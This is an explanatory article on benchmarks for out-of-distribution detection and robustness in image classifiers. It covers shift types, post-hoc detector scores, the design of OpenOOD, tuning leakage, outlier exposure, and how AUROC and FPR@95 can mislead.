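# Benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection and robustness in deep networks: what they measure and where they mislead

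## What is distribution shift, and what do these benchmarks ask of a network?

Deep neural networks learn from examples, and researchers usually test them on more examples from the same source. Once a network is in use, its inputs soon start to differ from those examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives typical cases: images from another hospital's machines, lane boundaries in another city, and speech in another accent. This difference is called distribution shift because statisticians treat the training examples as draws from one probability distribution and the later inputs as draws from another.

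Two kinds of benchmark test a network under distribution shift. Robustness benchmarks mostly change how the inputs look and measure how many answers stay correct. Detection benchmarks mix in inputs for which the network has no correct answer, such as pictures of classes it wasn't trained to recognize, and measure how well a score separates them from the other inputs.

### Three pictures, three tasks

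Suppose a network that can only answer "cat" or "dog" is given three photographs. The first shows a badly blurred dog, and the second shows an airplane. The third is a sharp, ordinary picture of a cat, much like thousands in the training set, but the network labels it a dog.

The blurred dog is a case of covariate shift, because the input looks different but its correct label is the same. The airplane is a case of semantic shift, because it belongs to a class the network never learned, so neither answer can be right. The misread cat is an ordinary error of the kind classifiers make on their own test sets, and it involves no shift.

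In the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of shift in the joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. Covariate shift changes P(X) but leaves the set of labels the same. Semantic shift changes P(Y), and P(X) changes with it, because new classes bring new images. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) define covariate shift more strictly, requiring that p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, be identical before and after the shift. They note that nobody can test this assumption on unlabelled data, so a method that relies on it may fail without warning. Benchmark builders avoid the problem by starting from images with known labels, so when they blur a photo of a dog, they know the label is still correct.

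The system should still classify the blurred dog correctly (robustness), flag the airplane as unfamiliar (out-of-distribution detection), and flag the cat picture because the answer is wrong (failure detection). The table lists the right behaviour for each picture under each task.

| Photograph | Robustness | Out-of-distribution detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred dog | Answer "dog" | Accept | Flag only if the answer is wrong |
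| Airplane | No correct answer exists | Flag | Flag, since any answer is wrong |
| Ordinary cat, labelled "dog" | Ordinary test error, no shift | Accept | Flag |

The tasks sometimes conflict. If the network calls the blurred dog a cat, a failure detector should flag the image, while a detector of new classes should accept it. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the second version of a widely used detection benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) hold that a blurry dog is still a dog and the system should recognise it as one. Their "full-spectrum" setting includes covariate-shifted images of known classes among those a detector must accept. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions. In medical image classification, for example, a hospital may want the network to refuse any scan that departs from the training data, even if it shows a disease the network was trained to recognise. Whether flagging a blurred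 image is a success or a false alarm therefore depends on the application, and a benchmark's designers have to decide in advance which it will be.

### Out of which distribution?

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the distribution the network was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs do not. Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition in earlier work and supply one. Roughly, one distribution is OOD relative to another if some region of the space of inputs and labels contains nearly all of the first distribution's probability and almost none of the second's. They give the example of a picture of a car, which is OOD relative to a collection of labelled animals.

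Most image benchmarks use a simpler rule based only on labels. An image is ID if it shows one of the training classes and OOD otherwise. The field took time to settle on this rule. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and then used reviews of consumer products as OOD examples. Product reviews are also positive or negative, so by the label rule their test measured covariate shift. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, criticized this looseness more generally, arguing that high-dimensional data can shift in many irrelevant ways and that OOD detection becomes meaningful only after the context has fixed which factors matter.

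The definition is even harder to apply to large pretrained models. CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions, learned from so much material that few everyday objects are new to it. Miyai, Yang and colleagues report in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) that researchers who use CLIP now define OOD relative to the class names the user supplies. If a user supplies only "cat" and "dog", an airplane is OOD, even if CLIP saw many airplanes in training.

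OOD inputs also differ in how hard they are to spot. Near-OOD sets closely resemble the training data, as photographs of wolves would for the cat-dog network, while far-OOD sets are plainly different, as the airplane is. When the training data is CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues sort the test sets by content. They count pictures of other objects as near, and digits, textures and scenes as far. Sorting by content doesn't work for ImageNet, because its 1,000 classes cover so much that almost anything resembles one of them. For ImageNet they instead sort the test sets by how badly existing detectors do on them, and call the harder ones near.

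Open-set recognition and OOD detection are neighbouring fields that use much the same vocabulary. Both require a classifier to name the known classes and reject unknown ones, and Yang and colleagues regard them as the same problem studied under different conventions. Open-set benchmarks usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, such as six handwritten digits against the other four, whereas OOD benchmarks use whole other datasets as the unknowns. Open-set recognition also discourages the use of extra training data, which OOD detection permits. By 2024 Miyai and colleagues judged that the boundary had effectively disappeared, since OOD researchers had adopted the split-dataset design for their harder tests.

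Anomaly detection is less closely related to OOD detection. It treats all normal data as one group and does not need to distinguish the classes within it. Yang and colleagues use the example of a "not-hotdog" detector, for which steak, rice and cats are all abnormal. The deviation may be a new kind of object or only a surface defect, such as a scratch on a factory part, so anomaly detection often targets the covariate changes that an OOD detector should ignore. Li and colleagues note that an anomaly can also be a rare case from the training distribution, so it does not require a shift.

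### A detector is a score and a threshold

A detector computes a number S(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold λ. In the convention used here, a high score means that the input looks familiar:

- accept x if S(x) ≥ λ;
- flag x if S(x) < λ.

Some benchmarks, including OpenOOD, reverse the sign so that a high score means OOD. Engineers commonly set the threshold λ using only ID data, at the value that accepts 95% of it. This requires no OOD examples, but about 500 of every 10,000 ID inputs will be wrongly flagged as OOD. There is no guarantee on how many OOD inputs will be accepted, because that depends on which ones the network encounters later.

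The four scores below are all post-hoc, meaning engineers can compute them from a trained network without retraining it. Yang and colleagues consider this important in production, where retraining can be too expensive.

**Maximum softmax probability (MSP).** For each class i the network produces a raw score f_i(x), known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the detector keeps the largest:

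$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Suppose the cat-dog network gives one photograph logits of 1 for cat and 5 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72 and 148.41, which add up to 151.13, so MSP is 148.41 / 151.13 = 0.98. A second photograph gets logits of 2 and 3. Its exponentials are 7.39 and 20.09, so MSP is 20.09 / 27.47 = 0.73. With a threshold of 0.9, the detector accepts the first photograph and flags the second. A gap of four between the logits is enough to push the probability close to 1, which is why Hendrycks and Gimpel warn against reading that probability as a measure of confidence.

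**Energy.** MSP depends only on the differences between logits. If the first photograph had received 11 and 15 in place of 1 and 5, its MSP would still be 0.98. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall size of the logits. With their temperature parameter set to 1, it is

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$$

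The energy score is the negative of a quantity Liu and colleagues call energy, which ordinary training lowers for ID inputs. The logits 1 and 5 give a score of 5.02, and the logits 11 and 15 give 15.02. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network gave an MSP of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, MSP accepted 51% of OOD images across six OOD test sets, while energy accepted 33%. The probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image improved less, from 90.9% with MSP to 91.9% with energy, and it fell on two of the six sets.

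**Mahalanobis distance.** The remaining two scores look one step earlier in the network, at the features: the list of numbers h(x) in the last layer before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each training class c, together with one covariance matrix Σ that all the classes share. The score is the negative squared distance to the closest class mean:

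$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance rescales the distance so that deviations count less in directions where the training features vary widely. Lee and colleagues tested the score on a CIFAR-10 network, using images of house numbers as the OOD set. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the score alone detected 55% of the house numbers, compared with 32% for MSP. Detection rose to 96% when they also perturbed the inputs slightly and combined scores from several layers.

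**Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour.** The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a standard statistical test and found that they need not. Their method drops the assumption. It rescales every feature vector to length 1, z(x) = h(x) / ‖h(x)‖, stores the vectors of all the training images, and sorts them by their distance from the new input. With z_(k) for the k-th closest, the score is

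$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\,\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. On one CIFAR-10 network, with the threshold again set to accept 95% of ID images, Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 38% of OOD images on average and nearest neighbours 29%. On a set of scene photographs, the rates were 84% and 48%. But on the house numbers Mahalanobis distance did better, with 9% against 28%, so a test on those alone would have favoured it. Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods and likewise found that none was best on every dataset.

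All four scores use a network trained only to distinguish the known classes. Li and colleagues argue that such a network is the wrong tool for recognising inputs from outside those classes.

### How the subject became a safety concern

Statisticians have studied outliers for decades, but the concern with neural networks took its present form in 2016, when Amodei and colleagues listed five research problems behind accidents in machine learning. By accidents they meant unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed systems. One of the five problems was robustness to distributional shift, which they illustrated with a cleaning robot. Harsh cleaning materials that worked well on factory floors could do a lot of harm in an office, and a robot that had never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap.

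Amodei and colleagues worried most about systems that fail silently. They had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings make confident mistakes on noisy ones. A medical classifier could likewise give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no doctor reviewed the case. They therefore set two goals for a system facing a new distribution: it should often perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly. Robustness benchmarks address the first goal, and detection benchmarks grew out of the second. They also asked what a system should do after it detects a problem. It could ask a person, but there may be no time in an emergency, and they considered this question mostly unexplored.

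Hendrycks and Gimpel turned the second goal into a measurable task later that year. They proposed MSP as a baseline, built test sets by pairing existing datasets, and separated the detection of errors from the detection of OOD inputs. Their results showed that MSP can be far too high as a measure of confidence but still help separate real inputs from noise. Given pure random noise, a classifier of handwritten digits assigned its top class an average probability of 91%. Real digits usually scored even higher, beating the noise in about 90% of random pairs. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), this work coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and its baseline was still not trivial to beat five years later.

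MSP tends to be low for both misclassified inputs and unfamiliar ones, so an operator cannot tell from a low value which has occurred. The difference can matter because a misclassified cat may need only a second look, while a stream of unfamiliar inputs, such as airplanes, means the system is deployed in the wrong place.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) divide their research agenda into four problem areas, including robustness, which is about withstanding hazards, and monitoring, which is about identifying them. They place OOD detection under monitoring, as a kind of anomaly detection. They compare the future operators of powerful AI systems to the crews of nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, who depend on early warnings. Detectors must catch most hazards with few false alarms, because people who hear too many alarms stop responding to them.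 They also propose using detectors to notice malicious use, since people who misuse a system have reason to try methods nobody has seen before. At the time, detectors for large-scale images still could not reliably tell that random noise was anomalous.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, try to make the connection to safety more exact by matching particular causes of shift with particular safety problems. In some pairs, a method for handling the shift also helps with the safety goal. In others, they argue that the two problems can be formally reduced to each other.

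## How is an out-of-distribution detection benchmark built?

Researchers build most detection benchmarks from existing image collections. They use one collection for the images a detector should accept and several others for the images it should flag. They also need rules about which images a designer may use before the final test, because tuning a detector on the test images inflates its score. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues fix these choices for four training datasets, the simplest being CIFAR-10.

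### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

The network trains on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for adjusting the detector and use the other 9,000 as the ID images in the final test.

They then pair CIFAR-10 with six OOD datasets. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, show other objects. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN house numbers, Textures surface patterns and Places365 scenes. They remove 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlaps with the CIFAR-10 classes.

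The two object collections form the near-OOD group, and the other four sets form the far-OOD group. CIFAR-100 is especially useful as a near set because its images come from the same source as CIFAR-10's, the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images. A detector cannot easily separate the two by differences in sharpness or colour, so it has to respond to the objects.

Many detectors have settings to choose, such as the k in nearest-neighbour distance. The benchmark reserves 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes for this and excludes those classes from the final test. The software tries each setting on the reserved images, then runs the final test with the one that gave the best result.

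Some methods also train the network on OOD images. To supply these, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet classes not in Tiny ImageNet. They used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to remove 203 classes related to CIFAR. None of the remaining 597 classes appear in the OOD test sets.

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ID image and a randomly chosen OOD image receive scores in the right order. Guessing gives 50%. OpenOOD reports one average for the near sets and one for the far sets.

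The ImageNet benchmarks follow the same plan on a larger scale. ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues leave it unchanged so that anyone can test an existing network. They also offer ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset, for researchers with less computing power.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | OOD images for tuning | OOD images for training |
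|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet | 597 ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet | 597 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Part of OpenImage-O | The other 800 ImageNet classes |
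| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Part of OpenImage-O | None |

The ImageNet-1K benchmark has no training outliers because ImageNet-1K has so many classes that it is hard to find images outside both those classes and the OOD test sets. Two more benchmarks, for full-spectrum detection, add covariate-shifted images to the in-distribution set, which lowers most detectors' scores.

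### Why measured difficulty decides the ImageNet groups

ImageNet's classes are too varied for sorting other datasets into near and far groups by content, and the two versions of OpenOOD group some of the same datasets differently. In the first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), Yang, Wang and colleagues put iNaturalist (wildlife photographs) and OpenImage-O (varied web images) in the near group. They reasoned that near datasets should differ from the training data only in their classes, while far datasets should also look obviously different. For the second version, Zhang and colleagues found that detectors performed well on both iNaturalist and OpenImage-O and moved them to the far group.

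A benchmark designer who controls the choice of classes can sort them by meaning. From a version of ImageNet with about 11,000 classes, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, picked 1,000 that resemble the standard 1,000 in meaning and another 1,000 that do not. SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images in 980 classes, comes from the "hard" half of their Semantic Shift Benchmark. NINCO is smaller, with 5,879 hand-picked images. No single scale of similarity in meaning covers these sets together with textures and wildlife, but all of them can be ranked by how often existing detectors fail on them.

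The claim that near-OOD detection is harder than far-OOD detection is partly true by definition on ImageNet, but on the CIFAR benchmarks it is an empirical finding with exceptions. On CIFAR-100, for example, MSP has an AUROC of 80.27% on the near-OOD sets and 77.76% on the far-OOD sets, so it does worse on the images that look more different to a person.

Difficulty also depends on the detector. Ido Galil and colleagues proposed a benchmark that sorts OOD classes into difficulty levels separately for each combination of network and score. Zhang and colleagues rejected that design for general comparisons because it would test two detectors on different images at the same difficulty level.

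### Tuning on the test

The rule about separate tuning images addresses a problem in earlier work. Zhang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 recent papers and found that several well-known methods had been tuned on the OOD test images. They also found no consistent pairing of ID and OOD datasets. Yang and colleagues had already complained that some researchers reported results only on datasets where their method did well, and that scores on some benchmarks had passed 99%, leaving no room for meaningful improvement.

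Results for Mahalanobis distance can depend heavily on tuning. Its inventors got their best results by combining several layers of the network, using OOD samples to set each layer's weight. In OpenOOD v1.5, the version that combines layers has a far-OOD AUROC of 73.90% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.72% for the last layer alone. Zhang and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but this reversal would be expected if the layer weights had been fitted to particular outliers.

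An early remedy came from Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, whose preprint appeared in 2018. Their scheme, OD-test, uses three datasets where earlier evaluations had used two:

1. Train the network on a source dataset, for example CIFAR-10.
2. Use a second dataset as sample outliers, and choose the threshold and other settings that best separate it from the source.
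3. Test the finished detector on source images mixed with a third dataset that played no part in the tuning.

For each method, they repeated this with all 308 compatible combinations of datasets and averaged the results. The test uses equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The clearest result came from a method included as a warning, an ordinary two-class network trained to tell the source images from the sample outliers. It was almost perfect on those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when a third dataset supplied the outliers. The network had learned what distinguished one pair of datasets, which is of little use for detecting outliers from other sources. In general, the more freedom a method had to adapt to the sample outliers, the more the two-dataset evaluation exaggerated its accuracy.

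In OD-test, the other methods also performed worse than expected, with average accuracies between 60% and 78% on larger or more varied images. The best method on those images was ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input before computing MSP. Almost every method was less accurate with CIFAR-100 than with CIFAR-10, which has the same image size and number of images, so a larger variety of known classes makes detection harder by itself.

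OpenOOD v1.5 keeps the separation between tuning and testing but not the rotation. Each benchmark has one fixed tuning set, drawn from the same collection as one of its test sets (Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR and OpenImage-O for ImageNet). The test images therefore show new classes, but some come from the same source as the tuning images.

### Training on outliers

A designer can go further than tuning and teach the network directly that some images belong to no known class. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the usual training objective:

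$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] \;+\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{outlier}}}\left[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log p_c(x')\right]$$

The first term is small when the network gives the correct class of an ID image a high probability. The second is smallest when the network gives all k classes equal probabilities for an outlier. The weight w, which they set to 0.5 for images, controls the second term's influence. If the cat-dog network is given a photograph of an airplane, the second term is 1.97 for probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and reaches its minimum of 0.69 when both are 0.5. Training therefore moves the probabilities for airplanes towards 0.5, which lowers the MSP.

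For the CIFAR networks, Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. Average AUROC with MSP rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. Some of the improvement carried over to quite different outliers. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at flagging emojis and letters from street signs. Images distorted with artificial noise did not work as training outliers because the network quickly memorised the noise pattern.

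Such results mean little if the training outliers resemble the test outliers too closely. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image that also appeared in the CIFAR datasets, but this could leave other images of the same classes. More seriously, the training and test outliers in the first version of OpenOOD shared classes, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A network could therefore learn in training what the test outliers looked like, which turned detection into ordinary classification with one extra category.

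Outlier exposure still helps when the training and test outliers come from separate classes, but unevenly. On CIFAR-100, it has the best near-OOD AUROC in OpenOOD v1.5, at 88.30%, compared with 80.27% for plain MSP. The near-OOD group includes Tiny ImageNet, and the training outliers are other ImageNet classes that look much like it. On the far-OOD sets, outlier exposure reaches 81.41%, and several methods trained without outliers do better. On ImageNet-200, its far-OOD AUROC of 89.02% is slightly below that of plain MSP. Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier data help mainly when the test outliers are similar to them, which is not guaranteed in deployment.

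### The ranking changes with the dataset

The table gives OpenOOD v1.5 results for six post-hoc detectors. Four use the scores from the previous section. The other two are ReAct, which limits unusually large feature values before the network computes its logits, and ASH, which removes a large share of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest. Each cell contains near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC, in percent.

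| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 / 91.21 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20 / 89.72 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.64 / 92.96 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| ReAct | 87.11 / 90.42 | 81.87 / 92.31 | 77.38 / 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |

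ASH is the best of the six detectors on ImageNet-1K but the worst on CIFAR-10, where it scores more than 12 points below MSP on both the near and far sets. Nearest-neighbour distance leads on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-1K, it beats MSP by about five points on the far sets and trails it by about five on the near sets, so the choice between them depends on which outliers are expected, even for a single training dataset. On the near sets of ImageNet-200, none of the later detectors in the table beats MSP, which dates from 2016.

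These reversals are too large to be due to chance. Over three training runs on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the near-OOD result was 0.20 points for nearest-neighbour distance and 1.04 for ASH, and the two methods differ by 15 points. But the ImageNet-1K results come from a single trained network, so a difference as small as the 0.13 points between MSP and energy on the near sets is weak evidence that one method is better.

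Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, had seen the same instability on small images. They compared MSP, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and a method of their own on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, using one training procedure and no OOD data for tuning. No method beat any other on all 16 pairs. Mahalanobis distance outperformed ODIN on 12 pairs when the network was trained on the full training set, but on only 3 when it was trained on a tenth of the data, probably because a covariance matrix is hard to estimate from few examples.

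Their results also conflict with OpenOOD's on which detector is better. Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on 14 of their 16 dataset pairs, whereas in OpenOOD v1.5 it scores below MSP in the near and far averages of all four benchmarks. The two teams used different networks and dataset pairs, and slightly different versions of Mahalanobis distance.

Tajwar and colleagues built two artificial datasets of points in a plane to show why no score can be best everywhere. In one, the outliers lie far from all the training points and from the boundary between the two classes. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from the boundary, so it gives every outlier a higher MSP than any ID point, and MSP's AUROC is 0%. A score based on distance to the training points gets 100%. In the other dataset, the outliers lie close to the boundary, where confidence is low, and MSP gets 100%. But a few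 stray training points lie near the outliers, so the distance score accepts many of them and gets only 32.5%. Both classifiers label every ID test point correctly, so accuracy doesn't predict which detector will fail.

They conclude that the general problem is too broad and that researchers should study narrower settings in which one method might be consistently better. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a winner partly to inconsistent evaluation. The results on the artificial datasets support the view that the problem is too broad, because the reversal there results from where the outliers lie, and a common protocol would not remove it.

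### Better classifiers are usually better detectors

Detection can depend as much on the network as on the score computed from it. Vaze and colleagues trained networks with three open-set recognition methods on the field's standard small datasets and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones. The opposite was plausible, since a network that fits the known classes very closely could be worse at detecting anything else.

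Their explanation relies on calibration. A network is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. The usual training objective would produce perfect calibration with unlimited data, so networks with lower test error should tend to be better calibrated, and their low confidence should be a more reliable sign that something is wrong. But calibration applies to the known classes and doesn't guarantee anything about confidence on new ones. The correlation suggests that the improvement often extends to new classes anyway.

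They then used the link to improve the baseline by training for longer, varying the training images more, and softening the target labels slightly, all standard ways to raise accuracy. They also replaced MSP with the largest logit. This simple detector achieved the best published result on four of the six standard open-set benchmarks. When they gave the leading specialised method the same improvements, its advantage became negligible. Some of the apparent progress in detection had come from comparing new methods with a poorly trained baseline.

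On ImageNet, the correlation across several types of network was 0.88 for classes close in meaning to the training classes and 0.63 for distant ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, did better than expected from its accuracy, but its pretraining had included some of the supposedly unknown classes, so it was not a clean exception.

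Accuracy is a good guide to detection performance when comparing networks of one type, but a weaker one across types. In OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues tested two transformers with accuracies of 81.14% and 81.59% on ImageNet-1K, against 76.18% for the ResNet-50 in the table above. They expected the transformers to detect better but found no clear advantage. ASH and ReAct performed much worse on the transformers, while a modified Mahalanobis distance performed better. They suspect that designers had fitted most post-hoc scores to ResNets and similar networks. Shafaei and colleagues had also found that several detectors worked better on VGG, an older type of network, than on a ResNet that classified images more accurately.

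Training changes within one type can still bring large gains. AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each training image, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-1K from 76.18% to 77.63%. With ASH as the detector, near-OOD AUROC rose by four points to 82.16%, almost twice the gain from replacing MSP with ASH on the network with standard training. Researchers therefore have to compare detectors on the same network, or they may attribute a gain from training to the detector.

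### Scores and datasets in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used all four OpenOOD benchmarks to compare its own post-hoc detector, FOLD, with 13 earlier ones. FOLD measures how sharply the energy score curves when the network's features change slightly. The curvature is near zero when the network puts almost all its probability on one class, and it grows when the probability is spread over classes that the last layer treats very differently.

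Park and colleagues average AUROC over all OOD sets without separating near from far. The best results in their comparison are:

- CIFAR-10: 92.46%, with FOLD
- CIFAR-100: 82.22%, with FOLD combined with ReAct
- ImageNet-200: 89.68%, with FOLD combined with ASH
- ImageNet-1K: 88.71%, with ASH alone, a method from 2023

These are the best results from one group of post-hoc detectors on standard networks, and older work that also changed the training had already exceeded some of them. Averaged the same way, the OpenOOD v1.5 results are 95.6% for outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 and 90.5% for ASH with AugMix on ImageNet-1K.

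The single average also favours detectors that do well on easy images, because there are four far sets and two near sets on CIFAR, and three far sets and two near sets on ImageNet. On ImageNet-1K, nearest-neighbour distance is one point ahead of MSP in this average but five points behind on the near sets.

Tuning still affects the comparison. FOLD has a setting that controls how far it evens out the overall size of the features, and the best value differs between CIFAR and ImageNet. With manually chosen values, the version with ReAct averages 87.91% over the four benchmarks, 1.63 points above the best earlier method. Park and colleagues also offer a procedure that chooses the value from ID images alone, as an engineer without sample outliers would have to. The best average is then 86.24%, about the same as ReAct by itself at 86.28%. This is a stricter test than the earlier detectors had in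 OpenOOD, where they were tuned on separate OOD images, but most of the reported gain depends on choosing the value manually.

Researchers who work with CLIP often choose other combinations. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses ImageNet or a 100-class subset as the ID data and NINCO, ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-O as the outliers. It also pairs a 10-class subset of ImageNet with a 20-class subset, taking each in turn as ID. OpenOOD also uses NINCO, but Zhang and colleagues had warned against ImageNet-O, whose makers selected images that fooled one particular ResNet-50 with MSP. This selection puts that detector at a disadvantage, so a new method can beat it on ImageNet-O without being better on outliers that weren't chosen to fool it.

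## What do AUROC and FPR@95 measure, and what do they leave out?

Most of the detection results so far are AUROC values. AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, but using a detector requires one. FPR@95 describes a detector at one threshold. The two metrics can rank detectors differently, and neither measures how many flagged inputs will actually be out-of-distribution.

### How the metrics are calculated

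Write S_ID and S_OOD for the scores of a random ID input and a random OOD input. With half credit for ties, AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{ID}} > S_{\text{OOD}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{ID}} = S_{\text{OOD}})$$

Suppose the cat-dog network gives three pets MSP scores of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.60, and two airplanes 0.73 and 0.52. The pet scores higher in five of the six possible pet-airplane pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves it unchanged.

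AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the pair probability above, and also the share of OOD inputs flagged, averaged over all ID acceptance rates from 0% to 100%. Half the weight in that average goes to thresholds that flag more than half of the ID inputs, which few operators would tolerate.

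FPR@95 uses a single threshold λ₉₅, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs:

$$\text{FPR@95} = P(S_{\text{OOD}} \ge \lambda_{95}), \quad \text{where } P(S_{\text{ID}} \ge \lambda_{95}) = 0.95$$

An FPR@95 of 20% means that a fifth of the OOD inputs get through.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, describes the alarms themselves. Imagine flagging the test inputs one after another, starting with the most suspicious. After step j, the precision P_j is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and the recall R_j is the share of all OOD inputs flagged so far. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, a survey of detection in networks of linked items, calculate AUPR as

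$$\text{AUPR} = \sum_j (R_j - R_{j-1})\,P_j$$

with R₀ = 0. Researchers often call this version AUPR-out, because it treats OOD inputs as the ones to find. AUPR-in reverses the roles.

### Two meanings of FPR@95

The meaning of "false positive" depends on whether ID or OOD inputs count as positive. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang and colleagues) treats OOD inputs as positive, so a false positive is an ID input that the detector flags, and a true positive rate of 95% means that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) treats ID inputs as positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts, as in the formula above. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but FPR@95 can change substantially.

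Detector A scores 90% of OOD inputs below every ID input and the other 10% above every ID input. Detector B scores all OOD inputs above the lowest-scoring 10% of ID inputs and below the rest. Both detectors correctly order 90% of random pairs of one ID and one OOD input.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| OOD inputs accepted when the detector keeps 95% of ID inputs | 10% | 100% |
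| ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs | 100% | 10% |

To keep 95% of ID inputs, Detector B must use a threshold within the lowest tenth of the ID scores. All the OOD inputs score above that threshold, so it accepts all of them. To catch 95% of OOD inputs, Detector A must flag some that score higher than every ID input, which means it flags every ID input as well.

A researcher who counts ID inputs as positive would therefore report an FPR@95 of 10% for A and 100% for B, while one who counts OOD inputs as positive would report 100% for A and 10% for B. Neither detector is better in general. Detector A catches 90% of OOD inputs with no false alarms but cannot detect the other 10%. Detector B catches all OOD inputs if the operator accepts false alarms on 10% of ID inputs.

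Real detectors can also have an AUROC above chance and still be nearly useless at the usual threshold. On artificial graphs with new classes of nodes, Cai and colleagues measured an AUROC of 61.1% for one detector. With the threshold set to keep 95% of ID nodes, it accepted 91.6% of the OOD nodes, compared with the 95% that random scores would accept.

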